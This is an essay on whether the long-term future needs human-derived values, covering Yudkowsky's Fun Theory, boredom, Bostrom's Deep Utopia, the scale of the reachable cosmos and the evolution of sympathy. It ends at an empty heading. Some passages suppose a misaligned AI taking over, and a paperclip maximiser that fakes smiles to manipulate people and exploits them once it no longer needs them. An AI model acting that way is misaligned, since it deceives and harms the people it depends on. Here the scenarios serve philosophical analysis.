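# Human Values, Humane Values and the Long-Term Future of Civilisation

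## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Control of the future may one day pass from present-day human beings to agents quite unlike them: altered descendants, minds that run on computers, or machines with some narrow purpose of their own. Philosophers and writers on technology disagree about whether such agents would have to inherit human values for the future to be worth anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, gave an uncompromising answer in a blog post of January 2009, *Value is Fragile*, which the website Read the Sequences now hosts. Any future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals", he wrote, "will contain almost nothing of worth". (Metamorals are the standards by which people judge and revise their own moral views.)

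Yudkowsky treats inheritance from humanity as necessary for a good future, but he does not say it is sufficient. A future could inherit a great deal from humanity and still go badly. Without that inheritance, he predicts emptiness more than horror, calling the failed future "dull" and "pointless". He gives this prediction "very high probability" rather than certainty, so a critic has to show that good civilisations owing nothing to human beings are reasonably likely, and describing one is not enough to refute him.

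In the same post, Yudkowsky imagines an opponent who grants that Yudkowsky might dislike a future without human values, but attributes the dislike to provincial taste. The opponent can easily picture a galaxy full of agents who are nothing like us and take great interest in their own goals, and he is content with that picture. He considers it bigotry to tie the future to the prejudices of one species.

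Yudkowsky replies that he likes the picture too. He thinks a future that has gone well would contain beings who look nothing like him "even in their own imaginations", who enjoy pleasures he could not begin to share and form alliances for purposes he could never understand. But while his opponent expects this strange and wonderful galaxy to arrive if people stand aside, Yudkowsky holds that valuable things appear because some agent that values them acts to bring them about. He contrasts this future with one produced by a paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine that always chooses whichever action yields the most paperclips. Such a machine could fill a galaxy, and the result would be thoroughly alien, but nobody would be there to find anything interesting.

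The opponent has assumed a good deal about his galaxy without saying so. Agents who take an interest in their goals have minds and enjoy things, and presumably they do not repeat one experience for ever. Yudkowsky suggests that cosmopolitan people overlook their own preferences for such things because these are too familiar to look like preferences. That is a fair point against anyone whom the paperclips would dismay, but not against someone who would be indifferent to them. The opponent could also reply that evolution or competition might produce interested, pleasure-taking agents fairly often without human help. Yudkowsky thinks not, but he needs evidence about how minds arise to show it, which an appeal to the opponent's own tastes cannot provide.

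### A prediction, a judgement and a selection

Three questions are easily confused in this debate: whether human-derived values will shape the long-term future, whether they should, and, if so, which ones. The answers need different kinds of support, and a person can combine them in almost any way. For example, someone might expect human values to disappear and welcome that.

Whether they will is a matter of prediction, and forecasting technology is only part of that. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) sets out his Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, civilisation will eventually acquire every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Even if the conjecture is true, we cannot infer from it how anyone will use a given capability, or whether anyone will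 use it at all. For the same reason, Bostrom prefers the phrase "technological development" to "progress", which implies improvement. He does not think prediction is hopeless, though. We may know where a traveller will be five hours into her journey without knowing where she will be after one. The values of a distant civilisation might likewise be easier to predict than those of a nearer one if many different starting points lead to the same values, but not if those values depend on accidents along the way.

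Judging whether human-derived values should shape the future requires a standard that forecasts cannot supply, and philosophers disagree about what kind of thing that standard is. Moral realists believe that some facts about value are true regardless of what anyone thinks. In *Introducing Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) tends to use realist language but argues that antirealists can usually translate it by replacing the correct moral view with the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. This translation works for most practical purposes, but it works less well for this question, because an alien with no human ancestry might discover an objective moral fact by its own efforts, while nothing obvious would lead it to the preferences that a particular human would reach on reflection.

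Yudkowsky's sentence leaves open, above all, which human values to select. People value revenge and rank as well as kindness, and they have inherited all of these values. A calculation by MacAskill illustrates how much the choice could matter. He supposes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding extinction and permanent disempowerment this century, and that if it does, the future will be only 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent of the best. Removing every risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 points. Making the surviving futures as good as they could be, without changing the risk of catastrophe, would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large.

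These inputs are guesses close to MacAskill's views, and the ratio is very sensitive to them. With survival at 99 per cent and quality at 1 per cent, it is almost 10,000. He also concedes that improving the quality of the future is probably harder than preventing catastrophe. He counts a takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with those of the people it was meant to serve) among the catastrophes with roughly zero value, which is close to Yudkowsky's verdict. Still, on MacAskill's figures, most of the possible loss is in futures that avoid catastrophe but fall far short of their potential.

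### Values, successors and inheritance

A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something she wants only as a means. Suppose a woman takes the bus across town to see an old friend. If the friend moved in next door, she would still want the friend's company but would no longer have a reason to take the bus. Over the history of a species, something that began as a means can become something its members want for its own sake. Yudkowsky points out that natural selection turned useful steps towards reproduction into emotions that no longer depend on it, which is why people who never intend to have children still fall in love.

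Metamorals are the standards people use to judge their own moral beliefs. A child may think it fair that she should get the bigger slice of cake, then give up the idea when she sees that she would object if her brother said the same. Her view about the cake is a moral belief. The standard that made her drop it, that a rule of fairness should look the same to both children, belongs to her metamorals. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described how people develop such standards. Children choose between moral beliefs by simple rules of thumb and later use these to choose between more complicated rules, drifting towards consistency, freedom from obvious bias and accuracy about facts. He also imagined a planet where two political parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, disagree about which side of the road to drive on. Both ultimately want fewer accidents, so a fact about accidents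 would settle the matter. They have come to treat driving on their preferred side as a terminal value when it is only an instrumental one, and respect for evidence, which is part of their metamorals, would let them discover this.

The example helps explain why the 2009 claim mentions metamorals. A future that inherited only the moral opinions of one century would keep that century's mistakes. Yudkowsky wants room for change, but he argues that change for the better requires a criterion of what counts as better, and that this criterion exists only in human brains. Later agents who did not inherit it could still change, but they would have no reason to improve.

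A successor is any agent or population, biological or digital, that comes to control the future after present-day humans. Today's schoolchildren, who will be in charge in forty years, are a simple example. Human-derived values are those that a later agent holds because they were passed down, directly or indirectly, from human beings. A man who cannot bear to throw away bread because he grew up with a grandmother who couldn't either has a human-derived value. If creatures in another galaxy evolved a horror of waste on their own, their value would resemble his but would not be human-derived, because it has no causal link to humans.

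The kind of body an agent has therefore does not determine whether its values are human-derived or humane. A mind running on a computer that keeps its promises because people brought it up to care about keeping them holds a human-derived value, just as the grandson does. A biological human may lack humane values, meaning the values people would have if they were as they wish to be. A jailer who enjoys his prisoners' fear is biologically human, and he may well have inherited his cruelty from other people. A future controlled by his descendants would meet the condition of human inheritance in one sense, but few readers of Yudkowsky would want it.

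### The scale of the reachable universe

These questions would matter even if the future were confined to Earth, but they matter more if it is not. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates the upper limit that cosmology sets on how far it could extend. Because space is expanding at an accelerating rate, light leaving Earth today will never reach some galaxies. On a measure of distance that factors out the expansion, light that set out at the Big Bang could travel 62.9 billion light years in the whole of time. It has travelled 46.4 billion so far, and the remaining 16.5 billion light years are the radius of the region that people can still affect. Using a recent estimate of galaxy density, Ord calculates that this region holds about 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds up to 20 billion, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. The astronomical paper *A Map of the Universe* gives a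 compatible estimate that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars.

Twenty billion galaxies is the limit for travel at the speed of light. Spacecraft travelling at a tenth of that speed could reach only about a thousandth as many, or some 20 million, because volume grows with the cube of distance. Ord also assumes the standard model of cosmology, which fits observations well. But observations do not yet rule out every alternative, and some alternatives set no finite limit on the number of reachable galaxies.

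Each year of delay puts about three more galaxies out of reach for ever, or about one part in five billion of the reachable total. A wait of a million years would lose about 0.02 per cent. Ord concludes that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved what civilisation did in each galaxy by even one part in five billion. Taking time to work out which values to carry into space would therefore sacrifice very little, provided that nobody less patient sets out first. Ord also mentions the difficulty that, over billions of years, a civilisation's values might drift so far that we would hesitate to say the original had survived. He finds it unclear whether this would generally be for better or worse.

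Decisions about who settles which star systems could have extremely long-lasting effects. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes one way this could happen in *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever receives one in the first allocation could keep it indefinitely. Owners might later trade systems or give them away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first. Almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, as *How to make the future better* observes, so the first allocation would cover nearly everything. The essay therefore raises the option of delaying widespread settlement.

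The mechanism rests on a guess about interstellar warfare that no one can currently test. MacAskill's broader estimate, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, is also a personal judgement. He expects the variance in the future's value, roughly the spread between the good and bad outcomes still possible, to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or disempowerment by AI. If he is even approximately right, people alive today will help decide which values the rest of the future starts with.

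### A short history

Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, a study of how to design an AI whose conduct people would call friendly, on 15 June 2001 through the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2004, Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* asked whether competition might eliminate consciousness and the activities that people enjoy for their own sake. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, from the same year, proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought longer and were more as they wish to be. In 2008 and 2009 Yudkowsky wrote a series of posts for the blog Overcoming Bias on what he called Fun Theory, about what would make a very long future worth living in. *Value is Fragile* appeared on 29 January 2009, according to a later reposting, *[SEQ RERUN] Value is Fragile*. Forethought's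 *Better Futures*, a series of five main essays and a supplement published on 3 August 2025, moved the emphasis from preventing worthless futures to improving the ones in which humanity survives. MacAskill has since continued this work. Forethought lists his "Viatopia" and, with Guive Assadi, "Beyond Existential Risk", both from January 2026.

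## What would make a very long future enjoyable

George Orwell complained that nobody had managed to describe a heaven in which an ordinary person would actively want to live. Christian writers either called it indescribable or filled it with gold, precious stones and endless hymns. *Fun Theory*, an overview of Yudkowsky's posts on the subject, quotes the remark because critics make the same complaint about longer lives and ambitious technology. If a perfect world would bore the people in it, there is little reason to work towards one. Orwell also disliked the wise horses in *Gulliver's Travels*, who are free of human failings. Yudkowsky's *Eutopia is Scary* quotes him calling them dreary creatures who care mostly about avoiding fuss.

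Bostrom describes a similar difficulty in a podcast interview (Clearer Thinking: *The path to utopia*, 2024). The present world would plainly be better without childhood leukaemia. But if we keep adding improvements of this kind, the result eventually stops looking attractive, much as a face can after too much plastic surgery. He suspects this is because our goals depend on where we are now, so a very different life looks like somebody else's.

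In his series on Fun Theory, an idea he first sketched in 2002, Yudkowsky tries to identify what the dull utopias lack. If he is right, an enjoyable future has to meet many specific conditions, and agents with quite different values would have no reason to meet them.

### The conditions

Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), which condenses the series into advice for anyone imagining a better world, argues that a good future clears away drudgery to make room for better challenges, without abolishing effort. Yudkowsky shows where abolishing effort would lead by extending a familiar prophecy, in which machines do all the work and people play computer games to avoid boredom. Games also take effort, so someone will write a program that helps players past the hard parts, and then it would be simpler to make the games easy in the first place. The logical end is a person staring forever at a screen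 that reads "YOU WIN".

The challenge has to be real. If the organisers of a race have secretly arranged for one runner to win, she lacks something she thinks she has, even if she never finds out. People must also rely at least partly on their own skill. Our ancestors strung their own bows and whittled their own flutes, while imagined futures tend to offer people increasingly powerful buttons that they understand less and less. Yudkowsky would rather ask what the inhabitants could do with their own bodies and brains, or with tools they know how to build. Readers of *Local Ordinances of Fun*, Alicorn's response to his list, argued over what people would give up by living this way. One asked whether it would really be so bad to keep cooking for oneself when one could eat at a nine-star restaurant.

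Yudkowsky says choices must have lasting consequences, because one superb video game after another does not add up to a life story. He also thinks people should plan their own futures, so he would rather they live under good, stable rules that apply to everyone than have a benevolent power adjust each person's circumstances. Extra options can do harm, he thinks, because being able to bypass a challenge makes it feel less real, even to someone who never does so.

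Finally, a good life needs other people with minds of their own. They are among the most complicated things we deal with, and we deal with them through sympathy, which we do not extend to a machine with levers. Yudkowsky therefore warns against artificially perfect lovers, who would make life simpler and poorer. He also thinks most people dislike being overshadowed. Our ancestors lived in bands of about fifty, where someone could be the best singer or have a say in the group's decisions. A person who competes with billions of others, or with vastly superior machines, has little chance of either.

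### Fun, pleasure, satisfied preference and meaning

Yudkowsky most wants to rescue Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer lives as software and can change his own desires. He has studied the brain for sixty-seven years and written over three hundred comic operas, and when we meet him he is carving table legs. He has made 162,329 and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Yudkowsky calls the passage "utterly horrifying" in *Complex Novelty* (2008).

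Peer has plenty of pleasure and is getting exactly what he wants. Someone who thinks a life goes well when it feels good, or when the person's preferences come true, therefore has trouble saying what is wrong with Peer's life. Yudkowsky objects that the last table leg taught Peer nothing he had not learned from the others. He uses "fun" to mean enjoyment of an activity that stretches the person doing it, so fun requires both the good feeling and something worth feeling good about.

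People can also get what they want without having any fun. Yudkowsky imagines a researcher who has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer when aliens offer her one for thirty dollars. She should take it, because the suffering of even one patient outweighs the pleasure of finding the cure herself. Such goals matter a great deal, but they cannot occupy a civilisation for a billion years, because nothing is left to do once people reach them. For the long run, Yudkowsky wants goals that are good to pursue as well as to achieve.

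Roughly speaking, people find meaning in serving something worthwhile beyond their own enjoyment. A man who nurses his dying father may not enjoy it at all and still think it the most meaningful thing he ever did. One commenter on *Complex Novelty* accused Yudkowsky of confusing meaning with enjoyment. He said that we study the brain to cure diseases, and that a useless mathematical puzzle does not become worthwhile because it is new. The criticism is partly fair, since novelty alone does not make a problem important. But Yudkowsky is asking what people could enjoy once the urgent problems are gone, and they might still enjoy a useless puzzle.

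### Boredom and the efficient searcher

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) includes boredom, with sympathy and consciousness, on a short list of human qualities whose loss would destroy most of the future's expected value. Most people would instead count boredom among the evils that a utopia should remove.

Yudkowsky concludes that we should seek novelty at a level between the small routines that keep us going and the general abilities that make us who we are. Nobody wants to tire of breathing, which we repeat all our lives, or of thinking, which is general enough to allow endless variety. But we do tire of playing one level of *Super Mario Brothers*, and we would still tire of it if the colours changed slightly each time. To a first approximation, something is new if it can still teach us something.

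An obvious reply is that any intelligent agent would need boredom, whatever its goals. A woman who has just moved to a town has to choose between returning to the best restaurant she knows (exploiting) and trying another (exploring). If she never explored, she would probably miss somewhere better. So perhaps aliens and machines would also get bored, and we need not worry about passing boredom on.

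Yudkowsky answers that an efficient agent explores only for the sake of what it might find. Suppose an agent has a billion periods ahead of it and 1,000 activities to choose from, and must try each one 1,000 times to learn how good it is. The trials take a million periods, or 0.1 per cent of the time. The agent then repeats the best activity for the remaining 99.9 per cent.

A longer list would not necessarily change this. Suppose that activities vary evenly in value between 0 and 1. The best of the first 1,000 will typically be worth about 0.999. The next one has a one in a thousand chance of being better, by 0.0005 on average, so the expected improvement is 0.0000005 per period, or about 500 over the billion periods. But the 1,000 trials would also lose the agent about 500, because an average activity is worth only 0.5 and it could have been enjoying 0.999. It therefore does best to stop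 at around 1,000, even if millions of activities remain untried.

These figures depend on how value is assumed to vary. If a few rare activities were vastly better than the rest, the agent would search for longer, and if the world kept changing, it would have to keep checking. A clever agent might also shorten the search by replacing most of its trials with abstract reasoning. But in every case it stops when another discovery is no longer worth the effort. A person with human boredom would still want something new after half a billion periods, and would accept a slightly worse activity to get it. Natural selection may have given us boredom because exploring was useful, but we now want novelty for its own sake. Yudkowsky imagines aliens without this desire, who forever play the most exciting level of the most exciting game ever discovered.

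The first commenter on the post, whom others call Robin, asked whether this was the human idea of boredom or only Yudkowsky's. He said that plenty of people are content to win the same way year after year, and that when they want a new car, they want it for the status. Another commenter said that some people have played *Mario Kart* thousands of times and still love it, while others must have the latest *Final Fantasy*. He proposed giving each group half the available resources. The *Mario Kart* players would need much less energy for their fun, so their half would last longer.

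One reply to Robin was that these lives vary more from year to year than they appear to, and that people would find a truly static world unbearable. That is plausible, but life can vary without our learning anything. Another comment on the post suggests that our interest in strawberries recovers if we wait six months between helpings. If all our interests recovered this way, we could rotate through 1,000 activities for a billion periods, doing each a million times, without learning anything new or getting bored. Yudkowsky concedes that our actual boredom probably responds to cruder signals than whether we are learning. He is describing how boredom ought to work in the long run, so it is hard to dismiss the suspicion that he has generalised from his own tastes.

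### Removing boredom

Peer could also have dealt with boredom more directly. *Utopic Nightmares*, a post about why utopias are hard to believe in, suggests that we might edit boredom out of our minds once the benefits of better technology no longer make up for having less than perfect pleasure. People would then enjoy whatever they were doing.

*Against Against Boredom* presents a simple model. An agent chooses actions to increase V, its estimate of the number of future states it could still reach. Its reward in each period is the change in V plus a constant, c. When V stops rising, the reward is just c. Humans seem to have a negative c, so we feel bad when this happens. Making c positive would make us feel blissful, but it would leave V unchanged and so would not improve our situation.

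In this model, boredom may also be useful because it makes people leave tolerable situations, sometimes for worse ones, and so find better ones they would otherwise have missed. Someone on a small hill who only ever walks uphill will never reach the mountain across the valley, because she would have to go down first. The post adds that we should not remove something until we know why it is there.

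In the discussion that followed, a defender of the edit agreed to wait until people understood all its consequences. But he thought that further growth might eventually bring too little benefit to justify giving up the greater pleasure. I find this hard to answer on the model's own terms. If V cannot rise any further, boredom no longer serves a purpose and only causes pain. Anyone who still objects to removing it has to hold that a repetitive life is worse whether or not it feels worse, which a hedonist denies.

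Yudkowsky accepts some such editing. He is happy for a mind that can see its own workings to stop being bored by them, as we are not bored by breathing. A commenter on *Against Against Boredom* proposed the less drastic remedy of leaving boredom alone and filling the world with interesting things to do. Whether that could work forever depends on how many interesting things there are to do.

### Whether novelty runs out

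*Complex Novelty* states that "learning is fun, but it uses up fun". A person solving her first Rubik's Cube may discover that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the others alone, an idea useful far beyond the toy. A second cube may still be difficult, but it will not give her that discovery again. Cleverer people generalise faster, so they might see at once that a larger cube poses much the same problem and get less fun out of it. On this reasoning, a very intelligent civilisation would run through its entertainments quickly and be left with repetitive activities such as carving table legs.

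Problems are fun when they lie between the trivial and the impossible. Yudkowsky points out that a chimpanzee can spend its life on tasks that would bore us but cannot understand a Rubik's Cube. As a mind grows, some problems become too easy, while others come within reach. Solving a Rubik's Cube, for example, makes it easier to invent group theory, the branch of mathematics that describes symmetry. The number of problems that can be written in N binary digits is 2 to the power N, and Yudkowsky thinks that even if the number of enjoyable ones grows only as N squared, there will be more than anyone could use.

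Whether a larger mind's supply of enjoyable problems lasts longer depends on how quickly it solves them. If a mind of twice the size has four times as many enjoyable problems and solves them twice as fast, its supply lasts twice as long. If it solves them four times as fast, the supply lasts no longer than before. Yudkowsky does not estimate how quickly either the supply or the solving speed grows with size. In *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), his first sketch, he argued from the step between apes and humans that the supply grows exponentially with intelligence, but admitted that he lacked the mathematics to show it.

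Yudkowsky also offers a more abstract reason for hope. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules. The Busy Beaver problem asks how long a machine with a given number of states can run before it stops, excluding machines that never stop. When he wrote, mathematicians had proved the answers for one to four states, which he lists as 1, 6, 21 and 107, and believed that the answer for five was 47,176,870. No single program can compute the answer for every number of states, because it would also let us determine whether any given machine ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this. New machines will therefore always behave in ways that no fixed summary covers. Yudkowsky calls the argument suggestive but not conclusive.

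The Busy Beaver argument shows that truths will not run out, but interesting truths still might. *With a Whimper* makes this opposing case, following the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. A theory must be simpler than the facts it explains, and there are more short truths than short proofs, so elegant results eventually run out. What remains might resemble Yudkowsky's example of a dull discovery, that 845 times 109 is 92,105. The Busy Beaver answers are inexhaustible because no finite theory captures them all, but this could also make the later ones tedious. Neither argument establishes when interesting truths would run out, and a supply that lasted a trillion years would satisfy most people.

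A population might exhaust discoveries sooner than a single mind would. One commenter on *Complex Novelty* supposed that people will learn to copy insights from one brain to another. A discovery would then have to be new to everyone to count, and anyone who worked out a known one again would know that she was pretending. He thought inventing puzzles to replace the missing discoveries would be no better than making table legs. But children enjoy working out things that their parents already know, and the *31 Laws* advise against telling people truths they could find for themselves. It is less clear whether people would still enjoy this if they knew they could have the answer at any moment.

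Bostrom is more willing to change what counts as interesting. In his *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, the essayist Scott Alexander reports Bostrom's suggestion that people who have lived for a billion years and are running out of art could learn to appreciate ever finer differences. That could describe a trained musician, who learns more about a quartet by hearing things the rest of us miss. It could also describe the player who is delighted because the colours in his game have changed, even though noticing them teaches him nothing about the game.

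### Purpose in a solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for if advanced AI turned out well and nobody's efforts were needed for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that Bostrom separates two degrees of uselessness. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work, and people need a culture of leisure. In deep redundancy, even leisure loses much of its point. People have no reason to exercise if tiny robots can train their muscles while they sleep, or to study if a machine can write the knowledge into their brains.

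The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, wonders whether automating work will mean an irreparable loss of value. He quotes a reassurance from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that hunter-gatherers might have thought life without hunting meaningless. This offers some comfort about shallow redundancy but less about deep redundancy, because the hunters' descendants found other things that needed doing.

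In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom's answer starts with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too easily. He then adds what he calls experience texture, such as appreciating beauty or understanding truths, and artificial purpose. A golfer, for example, adopts the arbitrary goal of getting a ball into eighteen holes, and using a club is part of the goal. People in a solved world could likewise adopt goals that include a rule against asking a machine to achieve them.

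Yudkowsky would agree about the effort, but his rule against easy bypasses makes him more doubtful that it would feel real. Present experience supports Bostrom's view. Alexander notes that a climber can already hire a helicopter to the top of Everest, yet climbing it on foot has not become pointless. Interest in chess has grown since a computer beat the world champion in 1997, according to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*. Being outclassed by a machine seems to matter less than Yudkowsky feared, at least to people who can still compete with one another.

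But Alexander doubts that even sport would stay exciting if we had complete knowledge. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody knows exactly what a given body can do. If a computer could predict every lift from the athlete's genes and training, the medal might go to whoever had not missed a session to attend a funeral. He finds more appeal in the book's brief suggestion that parts of the world might do without the protective technology, so that a climber who fell there would really die. He then asks what should happen if a climber lying in a crevasse changed her mind and begged for rescue.

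Yudkowsky and Bostrom have also looked for ways in which people could still help one another. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky imagined someone helping a loved one to conquer a kingdom in an online game. He thought this would count as real altruism only if the loved one wanted it so much that failing would make her unhappy, or if people changed their emotions so that granting a wish felt as good as averting a disaster. Bostrom suggested that one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, which would help the climber by giving them a reason to go. Alexander finds this a little gimmicky. Both schemes bring some unhappiness into utopia so that somebody can relieve it, and Yudkowsky was unsure that this was worthwhile.

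If all this still leaves life short of meaning, Bostrom has two replies. The first is that utopian lives might be so rich in beauty and pleasure that they would be worth living anyway. The second is to ask why it would not be enough to love and appreciate the good that already exists. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, as Hammerton reports it, requires a meaningful life to be directed towards the good in a way that produces value, which nobody in a deeply redundant world could do. Hammerton accepts that Bostrom's alternative is a plausible theory of meaning, but objects that Bostrom neither defends it against its rivals nor explains how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning.

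### Repetition and stillness

Fun Theory has the most trouble with people who do not want to be challenged. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Bostrom remarks that the 162,330th cup of tea (one more than Peer's count of table legs), drunk on one's two-hundredth birthday, may be worth as much as one drunk a century earlier. That is a little over two cups a day, a rather ordinary habit, and few of us would pity the drinker. A commenter on *Complex Novelty* made much the same point about carpentry. Yudkowsky had said that he might carve a single table leg if it taught him something, and the commenter asked whether he wouldn't carve all four so that he had a table.

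Religious practice often values repetition more directly. A family that keeps the same fast every year would not improve it by varying it, and Alexander observes that no robot can keep it for them. For this reason, Bostrom counts ritual among the few purposes that might survive in a solved world. Alexander has doubts about this too. He suspects that if people became clever enough to establish which religion was true, going to church might feel like filling in a tax return.

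Yudkowsky objects that heaven appeals mainly to people who are tired. Never working again sounds wonderful to an exhausted peasant, but he asks us to picture an ordinary day two months later. A former Bible college student replied, in the comments on the *31 Laws*, that Yudkowsky had the wrong heaven in mind. The last two chapters of Revelation promise an end to death, mourning and pain, and say nothing about singing hymns for ever. Bostrom mentions another traditional picture, in which the blessed feel love and happiness from contemplating perfect goodness. Yudkowsky says he would not want to be a passive experiencer. That is a good reason for him not to become one, but it may not apply to everyone. A monk who has kept the same hours of prayer for forty years, for example, has had much longer than two months to find out whether they bore him.

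## Whether advanced minds would care about others

Yudkowsky ranked sympathy even above boredom among the qualities a good future needs. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone who has sympathy. Suppose a fishing boat's engine fails off a remote island, and three islanders go out to tow it in. Ana cannot bear to think of the crew drifting in the dark. Bela expects the crew's village to return the favour one day. Caro would rather strip the boat, but helps because the coastguard would find out.

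Suppose three islanders, Ana, Bela and Caro, all help the crew of a boat in distress. Ana feels sympathy, so the crew's suffering matters to her in itself. Bela is moved by reciprocity and helps because she expects help in return. Caro shows strategic restraint, avoiding harm to others because she fears the consequences for herself. Their behaviour looks the same from the shore, but it would differ in other circumstances. If the crew came from a village that the islanders would never need, Bela would stay at home, and if the coastguard station closed, Caro would take the boat. Agents who controlled the long-term future might need nobody's help and have nobody to fear, so the fate of those at their mercy would depend greatly on whether these agents felt sympathy, as Ana does.

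### How sympathy may have evolved

In *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), Yudkowsky distinguishes sympathy from empathy, which he treats as a way of predicting people. Brains, unlike cars, are too complicated for us to work out from scratch, but we can use our own as a model by imagining ourselves in another person's place and noticing how we would react. He connects this ability with mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Empathy doesn't guarantee kindness, since a swindler also needs to know what his victim is feeling.

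Sympathy makes us wince when someone else is hurt and want the hurt to stop. Yudkowsky suggests that this may have begun with a mother's love for her children. What our ancestors' relatives wanted was usually related to their reproductive success, so evolution favoured helping them get it. The brain could already mirror other people, and sharing their feelings was only a short step further. An abstract desire for relatives to get what they want was possible in theory, but it would have required a whole definition of wanting.

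Sympathy for allies came next. The most formidable person in a tribe is often the one with the most friends, and someone who is happy when her friends are happy will find many ways to please them. Vampire bats help one another in a narrower way, by donating blood. On Yudkowsky's account, reciprocity helped to produce sympathy, but people who feel it, such as a man who sits up with a dying friend, are not secretly calculating what they will get in return.

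The story is plausible, though Yudkowsky offers it tentatively. *The evolution of cooperation* (1981), a paper in *Science*, supports the part about reciprocity. Its model and computer tournament indicate that cooperation based on reciprocity can begin in an asocial world and, once established, resist invasion by other strategies. But the model is meant to cover bacteria as well as primates, so reciprocity evidently does not require feelings.

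Yudkowsky thinks other kinds of mind could work without empathy, and therefore without sympathy. A computer could predict a person by running a separate model of her, leaving its own state unchanged, so it would have no mirroring machinery from which sympathy could develop. He imagines that a paperclip maximiser that still needed human cooperation would treat people as machines with levers, and might display a smile if that helped. He allows that a significant fraction of intelligent aliens could have sympathy, since it evolved once and could evolve again, but a machine need not share that evolutionary history.

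This argument shows that a mind can predict people without sympathising with them, but it does not rule out sympathy arising in some other way or being built in. One commenter on the post asked whom a sympathetic machine would feel for, and wondered about chess programs that lose and even rocks. Someone, evidently Yudkowsky, replied that human sympathy is only one way for an AI to be friendly and perhaps not the most reliable, because it would have to be exactly the right kind.

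### Cooperation without sympathy

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain by helping the other, but neither feels any kindness for his neighbour or trusts him to return the favour, so they work alone and both lose their harvests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the passage as an early example of the dilemma.

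The prisoner's dilemma models such cases with two players who each decide whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, he gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player who cares only about his own payoff should defect whatever the other does, because he will get 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects.

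Now suppose they play indefinitely, and one player will cooperate until the other exploits her, then defect for ever. Let d be the value of a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. It may be less than 1 because the other player is impatient or because the two may never meet again. He can choose between:

- cooperating for ever, worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d)
- exploiting her now, worth 5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d/(1 − d)

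Multiplying both by (1 − d) shows that cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, that is, when d is at least ½. If he exploits her, he gains 2 today and loses 2 in every later round. When d is ½, the later rounds together are worth as much as the present one (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1), so the gain and the loss balance.

If d is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and exploiting only 14. If d is 0.25, cooperating is worth 4 and exploiting about 5.33. A textbook chapter, *16.6 Supergames*, reaches the same threshold for two firms deciding whether to keep prices high, using payoffs five times as large. It also shows that a firm does best either to cheat immediately or never to cheat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an everyday application, that people are said to leave better tips in restaurants near home.

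A strategy can retaliate and still forgive. In the early 1980s, Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of repeated games. The winner was Tit for Tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move. It also won Axelrod's second tournament, but came fourteenth out of fifty in a similar contest about twenty years later. No strategy is best against every opponent. Against opponents who ignore earlier moves, for example, the best strategy is to defect every time.

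An opponent who can no longer retaliate is in much the same position, because her behaviour cannot depend on how the other player treats her. If she must keep cooperating, he gets 5 per round by exploiting her and 3 by cooperating. When d is 0.9, those choices are worth 50 and 30. The difference, 2/(1 − d), grows as d rises, so patience now makes exploitation more attractive. If she can only defect, he still does better by defecting, because he gets 1 instead of 0.

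Power may also be uncertain. Let q be the chance that she can retaliate after he exploits her, and suppose that otherwise she must submit for good. Cooperation is then worthwhile only if q × d is at least ½. If q is below ½, no amount of patience will protect her.

A player who will eventually lose the power to retaliate may not be safe even before then. If both players know when she will lose it, the other can exploit her in the round just before, without fear of punishment. She will expect this and stop cooperating in that round too, which removes his reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the present. This argument requires both players to know the date, which is rarely realistic, so uncertainty about it may sustain cooperation for some time. A commenter on *Sympathetic Minds* argued that a paperclip maximiser too weak to overpower humanity would make as good a trading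 partner as a human. Another replied that it would be too weak only temporarily.

A dominant agent might still fear punishment from third parties, or it might have bound itself before it became dominant. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) points out that an agent may lose beneficial deals if others cannot trust it, so it could have reason to make keeping its commitments a final goal and to let others verify this. It would then keep them even once it had nothing to fear. But this works only if others can see its goals, and it protects only those the commitments cover. An agent that had promised to leave human beings alone might still do as it liked with everyone else.

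### The orthogonality thesis

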